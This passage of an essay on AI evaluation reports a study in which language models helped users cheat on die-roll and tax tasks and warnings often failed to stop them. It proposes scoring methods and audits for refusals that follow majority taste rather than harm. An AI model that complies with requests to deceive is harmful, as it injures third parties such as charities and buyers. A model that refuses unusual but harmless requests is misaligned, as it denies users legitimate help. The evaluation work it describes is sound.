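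*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test suite for compliance with the Spec. A high score means that a model behaves as OpenAI intends, not that it suits a particular user. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour, and it also revises the document. *Model Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a revision on 18 August, only ten weeks before the current one. Evaluators should record which version they used, since an answer could comply with one and violate the next.

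### When the user wants the system to cheat

A system can do what its user intends and still behave badly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a task in which participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them.

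Köbis and colleagues assigned each of the 597 participants in the first experiment to one method. The 801 participants in the second could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating, and about half did. The two experiments gave similar results.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
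| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

People were much less honest when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it how. This makes it harder to measure how well a system follows the user's intention. Someone who turned the dial towards profit may have wanted the machine to lie, or may have avoided thinking about what it would do. An evaluator who treats every vague goal as an intention to cheat will credit the system with following intentions that some users never fully formed.

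Written instructions are easier to interpret. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine agents, and by their own account about a quarter of these asked for some dishonesty. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned money for complying. The machine agents were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. When Köbis and colleagues gave the models 55 requests for full cheating, which meant always reporting a 6, Llama complied 79% of the time and each of the others 98%.

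A fourth study used 869 people as human agents in a tax task. Participants earned income by sorting numbers, then had to declare it and pay a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of full cheating requests in the die task. Human agents complied with about 25–40% of these requests across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money.

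The machines matched the user's intention much better than the people did, but the people did better on honesty. Both nearly always followed honest instructions, so a test with only honest users would have found almost no difference between them.

Köbis and colleagues also added one of three warnings to the die task: a general reminder about honesty and harm, a statement that inaccurate reporting is dishonest, or a prohibition on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the warnings. The other three models still complied with most cheating requests unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's request. A general statement of values is therefore weak evidence that a system will respect a limit, and an evaluator has to test the behaviour itself.

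These models are far behind current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The stakes were only pennies, and a model that helps someone misreport a die roll might still refuse to help Victor. The participants came from broad US samples and weren't chosen for having unusual values.

### One score or two

The simplest way to include other people in an evaluation is to average two scores, one for fit to the user and one for the effect on others. The invented scores below run from 0 to 10, where 10 is best.

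| Reply | Fit to the user | Effect on others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes Victor's false advert | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Refuses to help Victor | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Mistakes Marta's candour for hostility and drafts a public rebuke | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Tells Marta to have a private word | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All four replies average 5, although one deceives a buyer, one protects the buyer and two misunderstand Marta. Changing the weights creates a different problem. If fit counts for 80% of the total, the false advert scores 8 and the refusal 2. In any weighted average that rewards fit, a system can make up for some harm to strangers by pleasing its user more.

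Reporting the two scores separately reveals what is wrong with the false advert and the rebuke. But refusing Victor and telling Marta to have a private word still get identical scores, 0 for fit and 10 for the effect on others. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to consider what else the assistant could have written:

lost fit = fit of the best acceptable answer − fit of the actual answer

The AI system could have written Victor an honest advert that disclosed the fault and asked a lower price. Suppose he would give that a 3. Refusing him outright then lost 3 points of fit, which made the refusal a little unhelpful, but no acceptable answer could have given him what he really wanted. The system could have written Marta a polite script for the meeting, which was worth 10 to her. Advising a private word instead lost all 10 points, so that advice was a complete failure.

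The evaluator can also ask the model what the user wants before the model answers the request. A model that understood Victor would reply that he wants to hide the fault, while one that misread Marta might reply that she wants to avoid a scene. This reply may not reflect what determined the model's answer to the request, so the check can supplement the scores but not replace them.

Evaluators can sensibly treat serious harm as pass or fail, then score fit only among the answers that pass, so that a good fit can't make up for a dangerous answer. They should still publish the effect on others as a number, because a pass can hide smaller harms, such as the hurt to Daniel's sister. Separate scores would also show whether personalised training had reduced safety, as Dong and colleagues found it sometimes did.

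Users can't supply the second score. Victor would probably think his advert harmless, and Marta may underestimate how much public correction hurts. Where possible, the evaluator should ask the person affected, such as Marta's coworker, to rate each script without knowing which one Marta prefers.

### When the floor is only majority taste

Someone still has to decide what counts as harm, and people easily mistake the unfamiliar for the harmful. If most reviewers think it cruel to miss a sister's wedding over a bar, they may mark Daniel's message as harmful. An assistant that wrote it for him would then fail on safety, while one that pressed him to attend would pass, so the safety score would again measure agreement with the majority's values.

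Using the law instead doesn't fully prevent this. O'Keefe and colleagues see US legislation's need for broad support as an advantage, but a small religious group may not have the votes to protect its customs. Courts and constitutional rights help where they exist. Rules written by companies have the opposite weakness, because the people who develop AI are a narrow slice of the world's population.

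There is little direct evidence on how often refusal rules track taste instead of harm, but an evaluator could test for it by varying how common a request is while keeping its harm constant. OpenAI's tobacco example would make a good starting point. The evaluator could ask for a business plan for cigarettes, then for an unfamiliar legal product with similar health risks. A model that helped with the first and moralised about the second would be responding to familiarity. Repeating this with many matched requests might produce refusal rates like these invented ones:

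| | Common request | Unusual request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless to others | 2% | 12% |
| Harmful to others | 70% | 90% |

The top row shows that people with unusual but harmless requests get refused six times as often, though the bottom row alone might look like healthy caution. With 100 requests in each cell, that difference of ten percentage points would be nearly three standard errors, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

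The model could also treat the two requests differently for reasons other than bias. It may know less about the risks of an unusual activity, or people may use odd requests to disguise bad intentions more often than ordinary ones. To test the first explanation, the evaluator could state the risk in both prompts, giving the death rate for Ines's climb and for an equally dangerous popular sport. If the model still refused only Ines, ignorance of the risk wouldn't explain the refusal.

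Another useful check is to reverse the norm. Daniel won't attend a wedding with a bar, so the evaluator can invent a guest who won't attend one without a bar. Both refusals would disappoint the couple, so if the assistant urges Daniel to reconsider but readily helps the other guest decline, the couple's disappointment doesn't explain the difference.

An audit should also examine whose requests the model refuses. Two models with the same overall refusal rate could treat groups quite differently, as Jiang and colleagues found with accuracy. The evaluator could take requests that independent reviewers consider harmless and compare refusal rates across religions, countries and income groups. The evaluator could also use these requests to compare refusal rates between users whose values are close to their group's average and users whose values are far from it.

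The reviewers' judgments need checking too. Suppose 90% of reviewers want to forbid a practice, and the 10% who object all belong to the one religious minority that follows it. A simple vote would add the ban to the floor. Giving every group a veto would let groups that approve of hurting outsiders block limits on doing so. The evaluator could instead require reviewers to name who gets hurt and how, then ask those people for their views. A buyer could easily explain what is wrong with Victor's advert. Daniel's sister might be upset by his message, but she could well object more to an assistant that had talked him into coming.
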